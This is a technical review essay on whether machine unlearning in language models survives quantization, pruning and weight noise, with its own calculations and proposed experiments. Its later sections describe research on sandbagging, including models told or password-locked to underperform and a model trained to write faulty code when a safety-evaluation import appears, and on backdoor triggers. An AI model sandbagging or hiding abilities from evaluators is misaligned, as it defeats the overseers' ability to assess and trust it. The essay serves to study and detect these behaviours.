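*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, 0.7% of weights change bin under gradient ascent with the retain loss and 0.9% under NPO with the retain loss. However, the caption defines this share as edits of at least half a bin, which is not the same as the share of weights that change bin. The paper also says that smaller edits never change a stored value, but the edit from 37 to 38 does.

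In the same table, the median edit is about a sixth of a bin for both methods, a far larger share than Sadhu and colleagues measured. For a third method, the median edit is above half a bin, yet only 5.6% of edits are listed as that large. At least half of the edits must be as large as the median, so the table should be treated with caution. Across the two studies, the typical edit ranges from about 0.1% to about 17% of a bin, so it is hard to say how small unlearning edits are in general.

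### Does protecting the retain set keep edits small?

Sadhu and colleagues argue that small edits are unavoidable, and that raising the learning rate would not solve the problem. Their Proposition 1 limits the change δ to each weight if unlearning may raise the loss on the retain set by no more than ε:

$$|\delta|\leq\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n\bar F}}$$

Here n is the number of weights that unlearning edits, and F̄ is their average Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on the retain set respond to a change in a weight. Sadhu and colleagues give no proof, but the formula follows from the simplifying assumptions that the retain loss is at a minimum before unlearning and that each weight affects it independently. Changing each of the n weights by δ then raises the loss by about ½nF̄δ², and setting this equal to ε gives the limit.

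For all 8.03 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, with ε = 0.02 and F̄ = 1, the limit is 2.2e-6, about 380 times smaller than the bin width of 8.4e-4. Editing fewer weights allows a larger change to each, but for that change to reach the bin width, a method could edit only about 57,000 weights, less than 0.001% of the model. This is one reason some methods designed to survive compression concentrate the edit in a small part of the model.

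The proposition limits only the average size of the edits, not the size of each one. With the same numbers, a single weight could change by 0.2 if the others did not change.

The value of F̄ is also an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If F̄ were below about 7e-6, the limit would be above the bin width and the argument would fail. A value of 1 implies that the gradient, the list of slopes that training follows, has a typical length of about 90,000, whereas engineers commonly cap its length at about 1 during training. The capped gradients are averages over many examples, and the gradient for a single example is longer, but 90,000 is so far above 1 that the true limit could be much higher than 2.2e-6.

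Sadhu and colleagues' own results don't fit the formula either. Their gradient-ascent edit to the whole model was about half the limit, so by the formula it should have raised the retain loss by only about 0.006. But the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.603 to 0.235, which is no better than guessing. The edit didn't protect other knowledge, so protecting it can't be why the edit was small. A low learning rate and a short run are more likely reasons.

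The formula probably fails because it treats the weights as independent. Unlearning changes billions of weights in a coordinated way, so many tiny changes push the model's output in the same direction, and their combined effect can be far larger than the formula predicts.

### How a small edit can survive rounding

Coordination also affects what happens when a model is rounded. The following calculation does not come from any of these papers. It assumes that the weights are spread evenly within their bins, that all the bins have the same width and that the edit doesn't move the bins. An edit δ smaller than the bin width Δ then takes a weight across a boundary with probability δ/Δ. If it does, the stored value changes by a full Δ, and otherwise it doesn't change. On average, the stored value changes by

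$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\times\Delta=\delta$$

Rounding turns a small change in every weight into a large change in a few of them, but the average change stays the same.

Take an edit of 1e-5 and a bin width of 8.4e-4, so that about 1.2% of the weights change bin. Suppose that one output in the network is the sum of 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and that unlearning raises all of these weights. Before rounding, the edit raises the output by 4,096 × 1e-5, or 0.041. At 4 bits, about 49 of the weights change bin and each adds 8.4e-4, which again comes to 0.041. The exact number of weights that cross is a matter of chance, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of

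$$\sqrt{n\,\delta(\Delta-\delta)}=\sqrt{4096\times10^{-5}\times8.3\times10^{-4}}\approx0.006$$

Almost 99% of the weights have the same stored value as before the edit, but the output still changes by about the intended amount. A small edit can therefore survive rounding even when it is smaller than the width of a bin.

Mishra and Mehreen's unlearned model shows that forgetting can depend on a minority of the weights. At 16 bits, 83% of its weights were identical to the target's, but its recitation score had fallen from 42.2 to zero. Even 16-bit storage rounds weights slightly. In the format they used, a weight near 0.01 can only change in steps of about 6e-5, which may be why so many weights stayed the same.

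The calculation also suggests that Ranjan and colleagues underreport the share of weights that change bin. If half of the edits are larger than about a sixth of a bin, and each of those has at least a one-in-six chance of crossing a boundary, then at least 8% of the weights should change bin. That is more than ten times the 0.7% their table gives for gradient ascent.

The example favors the edit because all 4,096 weights push the output in the same direction. If each weight were equally likely to push up or down, the intended shift would typically be only 64 × 1e-5, or 0.00064. The random error would still be about 0.006, roughly nine times as large. The intended shift and the random error are about equal when 57% of the weights push one way and 43% push the other.

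Real edits probably fall between these extremes. When a model trains on a single text, each weight is adjusted according to its input, so the changes tend to push an output in the same direction on that text. A forget set contains many texts, and the effects of different texts partly cancel out.

An edit with only modest coordination could produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. If 55% of the weights push one way, the intended shift is about 0.004, which is less than the random error at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the bins are one-sixteenth as wide and the error is only about 0.0013, well below the shift. But about 81% of the weights would still stay in the same bin at 8 bits, so counting those weights is a poor way to predict whether forgetting will survive.

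It isn't obvious why random rounding error would make a model reproduce news articles again instead of making it slightly worse at everything. Independent errors tend to cancel out when later layers combine many outputs, but a consistent shift remains.

The evidence on edit size is also mixed. On biosecurity questions, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy by 0.050 after Sadhu and colleagues' whole-model gradient ascent and by about 0.027 after the three-layer version. The three-layer edit was 17 times larger per weight, so the smaller rise seems to support the bin argument. However, the three-layer version had also forgotten much less. Rounding recovered 10% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed in the whole-model version and 12% in the three-layer version. There were too few questions for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that the larger edit survived rounding better.

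These assumptions may fail in practice. Weights aren't perfectly evenly spread, and NF4's bins vary in width. If unlearning changes the largest weight in a group, all the bins in that group change too. GPTQ also adjusts weights as it rounds. These complications could make a small edit more or less likely to survive, but even with them, an edit smaller than the bin width can still survive rounding.

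### Sharpness as an alternative explanation

Khan and Sohel offer a different explanation, in which rounding doesn't need to erase the edit. They suggest that the unlearned model forgets only within a narrow region of weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights. Rounding moves every weight a little, which can be enough to take the model out of that region and back to one where it remembers. They call this sensitivity sharpness and express it as a bound:

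$$A(\theta_q)\leq A(\theta)+\kappa d$$

A is accuracy on the forget set, θ is the unlearned model's weights, and θ_q is those weights after rounding. The rounding error has size d, and κ is the length of the forget loss's gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes around the unlearned model. In this set-up, rounding can move a weight by up to about 7% of the largest weight in its row at 4 bits, but only 0.4% at 8 bits. Because the error is so much smaller at 8 bits, sharpness can also explain why the forgetting survives there.

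The bound gives only the worst-case recovery, which occurs when the rounding errors together move the model in the direction that lowers the forget loss fastest. Errors spread over billions of weights are very unlikely to do that. The bound also combines accuracy with the slope of the loss, although a large change in one may barely affect the other.

Rounding moves the model much farther than unlearning did, which makes sharpness plausible but also shows how much it requires. With bins of width Δ = 8.4e-4, the root-mean-square rounding error is Δ/√12, or about 2.4e-4. That is 24 times an edit of 1e-5 and 200 times the whole-model edit that Sadhu and colleagues measured.

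Rounding doesn't necessarily move the model back towards the target, though. If rounding errors are effectively random, they are almost perpendicular to the edit, as random directions in a space with billions of dimensions nearly always are. For an edit of 1e-5 to each of 8 billion weights, they would typically cancel less than 0.03% of it. Such errors could undo the forgetting only if the forget loss fell in a great many directions around the unlearned model.

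For small random errors with variance σ², the average change in the forget loss is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H) adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. The slope drops out because random steps go uphill as often as downhill. The forget loss therefore falls on average only if this total is negative, as it would be near the top of a peak. Gradient ascent climbs the forget loss, so it might well end up in such a place, but the slope in Khan and Sohel's bound can't show whether it does.

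Sharpness is perhaps the more natural explanation for Khan and Sohel's own results. They rounded only the adapters, so the bin widths depended on the adapters' weights instead of those of the much larger base model. This makes an edit stored in the adapters less likely to be tiny compared with a bin. Accuracy on the retain set also barely changed at 4 bits, which they take as evidence that rounding did not undo all the fine-tuning. But the problems with their 8-bit results make it risky to rely on this experiment.

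Khan and Sohel saw recovery disappear at 4 bits, but it seems that there should be more recovery under the bin argument, because merging the adapters into the model adds a small edit to much larger weights. One possible explanation is that the adapters held both the knowledge of TOFU's invented authors, which the model could only have learned through fine-tuning, and the edit that hid it. Rounding could then have erased both.

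### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Comparing 4-bit with 8-bit quantization can't separate the two explanations. Going from 4 bits to 8 makes both the bins and the rounding errors 16 times smaller, so we should expect less recovery under either explanation. Researchers need a change to the weights that is as large as the rounding error but leaves the edit intact.

Adding random noise to the weights would help distinguish between two explanations for why knowledge returns after rounding. If forgetting is sharp, meaning that small weight changes in general can undo it, noise of the same size as the rounding error should bring back about as much knowledge as rounding does. Noise should bring back much less if knowledge returns because rounding erases the edit, since adding noise leaves the full edit in place.

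For a fair comparison, the noise would have to match the rounding error in each group of weights, because bin widths differ between groups. One way is to record the rounding error for every weight, flip its sign at random and add the result to the unlearned model. This keeps the size of each error but breaks its connection with the bins. Researchers would also need to add noise to the target and retrained models to calculate a recovery fraction in the same way as for rounding. Repeating the test with several random draws would show how much the result depends on chance.

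A stricter version would use the target model's rounding errors without changing their signs. Researchers would quantize the target model to 4 bits and then add the unlearning edit to it at full precision:

$$\theta_{\text{test}}=Q(\theta_{\text{target}})+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{target}})$$

This model has the same rounding errors as the 4-bit target, but the edit is not rounded. If it still does not reproduce the unlearned material while the ordinary 4-bit unlearned model does, then the material returned because rounding removed the edit. If both models reproduce it, the edit worked only in combination with the target's exact weights, and unlearning would be fragile even if compression preserved the whole edit.

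Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case noise would restore some of the knowledge and rounding would restore more. The cause affects how to make unlearning hold up. If rounding erases small edits, a larger edit would help, but it might leave a sharp model just as sensitive to other changes in its weights. If sharpness is the problem, unlearning would have to make the model forget across a wider region of weight space.

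## Pruning an unlearned model

Magnitude pruning changes a model in a very different way from rounding. At 20% sparsity, software finds the threshold t that separates the smallest 20% of the weights from the rest, ignoring their signs. It sets those weights to zero and leaves the others exactly as they were:

$$P(w)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |w|<t\\ w & \text{if } |w|\geq t\end{cases}$$

Rounding can erase an edit that pruning keeps, and vice versa. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the 4-bit bins are 25 wide, so rounding erases an edit from 30 to 34. Pruning with a threshold of 20 leaves both values unchanged. An edit from 10 to 14 crosses a rounding boundary and moves the stored value from 0 to 25, but pruning sets both 10 and 14 to zero. Pruning can also enlarge an edit. If a weight changes from 18 to 22, pruning sets the old value to zero and keeps the new one, so a difference of 4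 becomes a difference of 22.

### When pruning should reverse unlearning

We can predict how pruning affects unlearning by comparing the pruned unlearned model with the pruned target model. Pruning preserves edits to weights above the threshold and removes edits to weights well below it. It should therefore reverse unlearning if the edits are mostly to small weights, but not if they are mostly to large ones.

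An edit spread evenly over all the weights should also survive. At 20% sparsity, 80% of it remains untouched, and the weights that cross the threshold make up most of the difference. The following calculation, like the earlier one for rounding, does not come from any of these papers. If unlearning raises every weight by a small amount δ, the average change after pruning is

$$\delta\,\bigl(1-s+2t f(t)\bigr)$$

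where s is the sparsity and f(t) is the probability density of the weights at t, which I take to be the same at −t. The term 1 − s comes from the weights that survive, and 2tf(t) from those that cross the threshold. If the weights follow a bell curve, the bracket equals 0.996 at 20% sparsity and 0.93 at 50%.

In the earlier example, an output sums 4,096 weights, each raised by 1e-5, so the intended shift is 0.041. With Sadhu and colleagues' rough average weight of 0.009, the 20% threshold is about 0.0029. After pruning, the surviving weights contribute 0.033 to the shift. On average, 2.8 weights cross the threshold and add another 0.008, give or take 0.005, so the total still averages 0.041.

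Pruning could therefore help determine why rounding brings knowledge back. If the weights follow the same bell curve, deleting the smallest 10% changes the model by a root mean square of 2.6e-4 per weight, about as much as 4-bit rounding does. Deleting 20% changes it by about 7.3e-4. If forgetting is sharp, changes of this size might undo it even though an evenly spread edit remains. The comparison is rough because pruning always pushes weights towards zero, unlike random noise.

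Rounding is one reason to expect an edit to sit in small weights. Weights are often stored in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has wider gaps between neighboring values for larger weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that when training runs entirely in bf16, small updates to large weights are lost to rounding, and weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never change. At MUSE's learning rate of 1e-5, that limit is between 0.0026 and 0.0051. On the bell curve above, only 18% to 35% of the weights are small enough to change, and pruning at similar sparsities would delete most of the edit.

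Mishra and Mehreen's unlearned model, in which 17% of the weights changed, is consistent with this. But many training set-ups keep a second copy of the weights at 32 bits, where small updates can add up. *What a Weight Update Buys* reports that using such a copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further at low learning rates. Whether an edit is confined to small weights may therefore depend on a software setting unrelated to the unlearning method.

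### Pruning also removes knowledge

Pruning can restore unlearned knowledge only if it removes the unlearning edit and leaves the knowledge itself intact. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that pruning made language models recite less of their training text, and that higher sparsity reduced recitation further. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that removing redundant attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, also reduced recitation, with little harm to general performance.

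Pruning seems especially likely to damage facts learned in a short fine-tuning run. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to give new answers to batches of 50 factual questions. The score for giving the new answers fell from 0.99 to 0.65 after pruning at 45% sparsity. When they pruned first and fine-tuned afterwards, the score was 0.94, so the pruned model was still able to store the new answers, and the drop to 0.65 came from pruning damaging the edit.

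In TOFU and MUSE, fine-tuning implants the knowledge and further fine-tuning hides it. If both changes are in small weights, pruning removes both, and the model still can't answer. A low score after pruning is therefore weak evidence about whether unlearning had worked. As with rounding, computing the recovery fraction requires the target and retrained models' scores after the same pruning.

### A small test on TOFU

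The most direct evidence comes from a two-week project posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. It used versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had already been trained to unlearn 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors, by NPO, SimNPO or a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The project scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer, which was 0.881 for the target model and 0.116 for the retrained model.

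Magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity recovered 42% of the probability NPO had removed, about twice as much as 4-bit rounding. The score rose from 0.209 to about 0.49, and the recovery fraction, calculated with the unpruned target and retrained models, rose from 12% to 49%. If pruning lowered the target's score, the fraction after pruning would probably be higher than 49%.

For SimNPO and the refusal-trained method, recovery was 3% or less at every setting that left the model usable. The gap between these methods and NPO may not reflect a real difference, because the project tried 15% and 20% sparsity only with NPO. The other two were tested at 10% and 30%, but not at the level in between where NPO's recovery peaked. NPO had also started above the retrained model's score, so it had suppressed less of the target knowledge before pruning. At 50% sparsity and above, pruning made all the models unusable.

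The project compared free-text answers to 20 of the 400 forget-set questions, and the pruned NPO model gave none of the forgotten names, book titles or awards. This is compatible with its higher probability score, which is the average probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer when given the correct tokens before it. Many tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. Even at an average of 0.49 per token, the chance of producing a ten-token answer exactly is below one in a thousand.

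The size of the peak is uncertain because each experiment was run only once, on one small model. Still, the peak suggests that a test at one or two sparsities can miss recovery, since the range of sparsities that reveals it may be narrow.

### Larger models and other pruning methods

Magnitude pruning works poorly on large language models (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025), so studies of larger models tend to use other methods. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives on some sample text, and deletes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT also uses sample text to choose which weights to delete, but then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions.

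Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied both to Llama-3 8B after unlearning on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. The table gives accuracy on these questions, where chance is 0.25.

| Sparsity | Original, Wanda | Gradient difference, Wanda | Original, SparseGPT | Gradient difference, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
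| 35% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 55% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

After gradient difference, Wanda pruning at 45% sparsity raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.46, but it lowered the original model's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50. With 3,260 questions, a rise of 0.20 is far too large to be sampling noise. Using chance accuracy in place of a retrained model's accuracy gives a recovery fraction of 3% without pruning, which rises to 32%, 45% and finally 84% as sparsity increases to 45%. The pruned unlearned model was damaged but still worked, scoring 0.51 on MMLU, against 0.62 for the original model before pruning.

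If this result is sound, it is one of the largest recoveries on WMDP from any kind of compression, and the recovered knowledge came from the model's original training. The paper does not comment on the recovery. It recommends unlearning before compressing, because gradient difference worked even worse on a model already pruned with Wanda, leaving accuracy at 0.52 at 25% sparsity.

The gradient-difference rows probably come from different training runs, some of which damaged the model much more than others, so the uncompressed score is a doubtful baseline. The model scored 0.52 on MMLU before compression and 0.58 after 25% pruning. At 8 bits it scored only 0.35, although 8-bit rounding did not change the original model's score. The Wanda rows could have started from a model that had forgotten less, which might explain the 0.35 at 25% sparsity. The further rise to 0.46 is harder to explain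 this way, since more pruning should lower accuracy, unless each sparsity level also had its own run.

One possible reason for SparseGPT's different result is that it adjusts the weights that remain after pruning. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) describes how SparseGPT calculates these adjustments from sample text, while Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The adjustments keep each layer's output close to the unlearned model's, so they may also preserve the forgetting. But GPTQ compensates for rounding errors in much the same way, and on MUSE it brought back as much knowledge as simple rounding did.

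The bf16 explanation doesn't fit well here. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-5 for gradient difference. At that rate, weights up to at least 0.013 in magnitude could change, and most weights are probably smaller than that. An edit to most of the weights should largely survive pruning.

Neither pruning method reversed RMU's unlearning. Accuracy was 0.29 before pruning and between 0.26 and 0.29 at sparsities up to 55%. The results for gradient ascent alone are not very informative, because it had only lowered accuracy to 0.46 before pruning.

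In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eleven attacks, including Wanda pruning, on 65 unlearned models and found that fine-tuning generally brought back more knowledge than pruning. They pruned only 15% of the weights, less than the lowest level that Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried, so their experiment doesn't show whether the large recovery at 45% is real.

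### Choosing an answer and producing one

The TOFU project looked at free-text answers and found no recovered facts, while the WMDP experiment used multiple choice and found a large recovery. The question format may explain part of the difference. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pruned model often chose the right answer from a list but failed to write it.

Qwen3-8B was tested on questions in nine languages before and after Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity. Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly both by multiple choice and by writing out the answer, the pruned model could answer 28% only by multiple choice. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali. On the questions it could now answer only by multiple choice, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among roughly 152,000 possible tokens. A model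 that always writes its top-ranked token would therefore miss the answer.

Sampling several answers recovered many of the failures. Pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose the most likely token. But the share of questions for which at least one of ten random samples contained the right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Showing the model one worked example also cut the loss from pruning in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

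In the smaller Qwen models, however, multiple-choice accuracy fell as much as free-text accuracy or more, which looks more like real loss of knowledge. This is a reason for caution about the TOFU project, whose model had only about a billion weights.

These models also hadn't been unlearned, and each question came with a passage to read. The experiment shows that pruning can make it harder for a model to state an answer it can find in the passage, which is different from recalling a fact from its weights. Still, it gives a reason to doubt both pruning results above. More samples might still have produced the facts missing from the 20 failed answers on TOFU, and the higher WMDP accuracy doesn't mean the model could have explained the answers it chose.

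A better test would present each question in both formats and sample several free-text answers. The pruned target and retrained models would need the same test, because ten attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly.

### Pruning as a way to unlearn

Magnitude pruning takes no account of what a weight does, but researchers can also choose what to delete in order to remove an ability. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call this selective pruning. They delete whole neurons, units that each combine many weights, and score each neuron n by

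$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

Importance is usually the average size of the neuron's activation on the forget or retain data, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high score means the neuron is much more active on the forget data. In each of 50 steps, they deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores and then recalculated the scores, partly because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones.

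Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to try to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict ordinary text. In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on other text by about 20%. When they limited the loss on other text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. The ability to predict code was concentrated enough for pruning to remove much of it, but not without reducing accuracy on other text.

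*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) reports that ordinary pruning before unlearning brings the result closer to that of retraining. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found the opposite with gradient difference.

Deleting chosen weights doesn't guarantee that the targeted content is gone either, at least in image generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reported that pruning aimed at memorized training images seemed to hide them instead of removing them. *Roots Beneath the Cut* describes an attack that restores concepts after pruning has been used to delete them from such models. The attack uses the positions of the deleted weights, which are visible as zeros.

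## Random weight noise and hidden abilities

Rounding and pruning change each weight according to its value. Random noise ignores the values, and researchers can make it as weak or as strong as they like. They draw a random number for every weight from a bell curve centered on zero (a Gaussian distribution), multiply all the numbers by a noise level σ, and add the results to the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{noisy}}=\theta+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

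Researchers measure accuracy at many noise levels σ, starting from zero, and repeat the sweep with new random noise because each draw damages the model differently.

Adding noise to an ordinary model's weights should only make it worse. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) added noise to models' activations instead, and found that accuracy changed little at first, then dropped steeply and leveled off near the rate for random guessing. If accuracy rises before it falls, something in the model was probably suppressing the ability, and the noise disrupted that suppression before it destroyed the ability.

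### Models told to underperform

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this procedure to detect *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Sandbagging could make a model with dangerous abilities look safe. The team made the models underperform, in nearly every case by telling them to. None of the models had been through unlearning.

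The six models came from the Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 families, and the largest had 70 billion weights. They answered four-option questions from WMDP, MMLU and AI2 (grade-school science) under two instructions, one to answer accurately and the other to get most of the questions wrong. For the Phi-3 models, the second instruction included a claim that the future of humanity depended on it.

Tice and colleagues ran five sweeps with different random draws, each raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Their improvement ratio is the highest accuracy in any sweep divided by the accuracy without noise, so a ratio of 1 means that noise never raised accuracy. The table gives the ratio for the ordinary instruction first, then for the instruction to fail.

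| Model | AI2 | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.03 / 1.97 | 1.06 / 1.45 | 1.07 / 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.07 / 2.44 | 1.06 / 1.52 | 1.05 / 2.48 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.01 / 1.39 | 1.00 / 1.27 | 1.05 / 1.76 |
| Phi-3-small | 1.02 / 1.54 | 1.05 / 1.51 | 1.03 / 1.20 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.03 / 10.29 | 1.04 / 2.25 | 1.05 / 2.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 / 2.74 | 1.03 / 1.56 | 1.05 / 2.04 |

Noise helped in all eighteen cases where a model was told to fail, and it barely helped the other models. A simple classifier trained on the ratios of the five smaller models correctly labeled all nine cases in a separate test set, including the 70-billion-weight model.

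The ratios are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the starting accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it started at 9.7% or lower, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A rise from 2.4% to 25% would give about the same ratio as a rise from 9% to 93%. In the first case, the noise might only have made the model guess at random, while in the second it would have recovered nearly everything.

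### Models trained to underperform

A *password-locked* model is closer to an unlearned one, because its bad answers come from a change to its weights. Its developers train it to answer badly unless the prompt contains a certain string of text, the password. Including the password shows what the model can do.

Tice and colleagues tested one such model, based on Mistral-7B, and noise raised its accuracy on WMDP by a factor of 2.737. This is a single measurement, and it matches the ratio for Llama-3.1-70B on AI2 to three decimal places, so one of the two may be a copying error. Their work appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. By the end of that year, a larger test of trained models had given much weaker results.

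That test followed an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two other organizations, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. The researchers tried noise only after the exercise, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They added it through randomly filled adapters instead of changing every weight independently, and first checked that this method worked on models told to underperform. On those models, the improvement ratio was typically about 2.

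For the password-locked models, the average ratio was only 1.094 on tasks they sandbagged, compared with 1.038 on tasks they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

Part of the reason is that these models had less to recover. One of them, Cedar, was a 70-billion-weight Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-weight one unless it received the password. On a set of reasoning problems, the password raised its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90, a factor of only 1.20. Noise raised accuracy on the same problems by a factor of up to 1.25, so the best noisy copy may have done about as well as the unlocked model. But in the five cases where the password added at least eight percentage points, it multiplied accuracy by between 1.2 and 1.9, well above the average gain from noise.

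Noise also raised the scores of the second locked model, Oak, on reasoning and science questions that it was supposed to answer normally. Taylor and colleagues found that the improvement ratio rose with the gap between a model's accuracy and that of the original model before fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.74. The pattern was much the same with and without the password. They concluded that adding noise reveals underperformance whatever its cause. Some of this correlation may be an artifact, because a model that happens to score low in the noise-free test will have both a larger gap and a larger ratio.

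Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Exploration Hacking*, where they added random noise to the weights of a version of Qwen3-14B that they had trained to write subtly faulty code. The fault appeared only when the code imported a tool commonly used for safety evaluations. The model passed about 65% of test cases without this trigger and about 20% with it. As the noise increased, performance without the trigger fell steadily, while performance with it rose for a while before collapsing too. Three random draws of the noise gave the same general pattern, and noise also improved the performance of a similar model trained to fail biosecurity questions.

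However, Jang and colleagues added noise only to the adapters that contained the faulty behavior. The rest of the model, which held most of its programming knowledge, stayed intact. An auditor who receives a model as a single set of weights couldn't target the noise this way.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, reports that adding noise to activations barely helped a password-locked model solve 32 mathematics problems. The model did no better with noise when it always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random, even the best of 100 noise patterns improved its results only slightly. Noise clearly helped another model that had been instructed to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count. As in the auditing exercise, noise was better at overcoming an instruction than at overcoming a trained behavior.

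### Would noise work on an unlearned model?

A search found no published experiment that adds noise to the weights of an unlearned model and then tests for the forgotten knowledge. The closest work, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), studies noise in a model's internal representations. It measures how much this noise affects each layer when the model processes biology text from the WMDP forget set, and its authors expect unlearned models to be less sensitive than the original model. Lower sensitivity might make the forgetting harder to disturb, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge could come back.

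The sandbagging results may carry over to unlearned models. A model that still holds the knowledge it was meant to forget is underperforming, and Taylor and colleagues found that noise helps underperforming models even when nobody meant them to sandbag. They also suggest that developers could accidentally cause sandbagging by trying to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow unlearning method.

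But a model that sandbags may be easier to disrupt because a single internal signal can control whether it answers well. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for this signal in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. They then reset the activations along the direction of that difference, at a single layer, to their honest value. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The runs included models that were told to sandbag, fine-tuned to sandbag, or trained to sandbag by reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behavior.

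Random noise could sometimes flip a switch like this. Suppose each draw shifts the signal by a random amount and is equally likely to push it towards honest or bad answers. The chance that at least one of five draws pushes it towards honest answers is then 31 in 32. The push must still be strong enough to change the answer before the noise damages everything else. Even so, these odds may explain why the best of several draws often improves even though the average draw doesn't.

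The same edit failed at every layer when the team trained the model with *circuit breaking*, which pushes activations away from their original values across many layers. RMU works similarly but targets activations at only one layer. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular answers, and their objectives don't require a single signal that turns those answers on and off. If forgetting depends on many separate changes, random noise would have to reverse many of them at once.

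Random noise might still weaken unlearning even though it leaves nearly all of the unlearning edit in place. A password lock is also a fine-tuning edit, and noise can weaken the lock while leaving nearly all of that edit in place. For unlearning, the result would depend on how sharp the forgetting is.

Another difference is that an unlearned model has no trigger. Jang and colleagues' model wrote faulty code only after it recognized a particular import, so noise could have helped just by interfering with that recognition. An unlearned model gives bad answers by default, as Cedar did, so noise must disrupt the bad answers themselves. This could help explain why noise worked better for Jang and colleagues than for Taylor and colleagues, although the locked Mistral model also gave bad answers by default and improved a great deal.

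Noise doesn't always break a trigger either. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes adding noise to a network to disrupt a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer. In 1,000 noisy copies, the backdoor tended to keep working while accuracy on normal inputs was low.

Whether noise can recover an ability also depends on the type of knowledge. A sandbagging model can correct a multiple-choice answer by changing one letter, but a model must produce several correct tokens in a row to recover the name of an invented author in TOFU. The Alignment Forum post describes the prospects for recovering long, complex behaviors as especially poor.

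Models trained to reply "I don't know" are perhaps the best candidates for recovery, since a single learned refusal behavior could be hiding many facts. Rounding the weights brought back much of the knowledge in one such model, but pruning brought back almost none in another, so it is risky to predict that noise will work even for these models.

### False readings

Noise can raise an unlearned model's test score without recovering any knowledge. Gradient ascent often leaves a model writing gibberish, which scores zero on a multiple-choice test because it contains no answer letter. If noise makes the model produce letters again, its score on four-option questions could rise to 25% through guessing alone, so only accuracy clearly above chance counts as recovery.

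A preference for certain answer positions can have the same effect. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, told Llama-3-8B to underperform on questions with ten options. The model mostly chose options E, F and G, even after rotation put different answers there. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

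Suppose an unlearned model always chooses D on a four-option test where D is correct for 10% of the questions. Noise that makes it choose at random would raise its accuracy to 25%, an improvement ratio of 2.5. Researchers can prevent this increase by rotating the options so that the correct answer appears equally often in every position.

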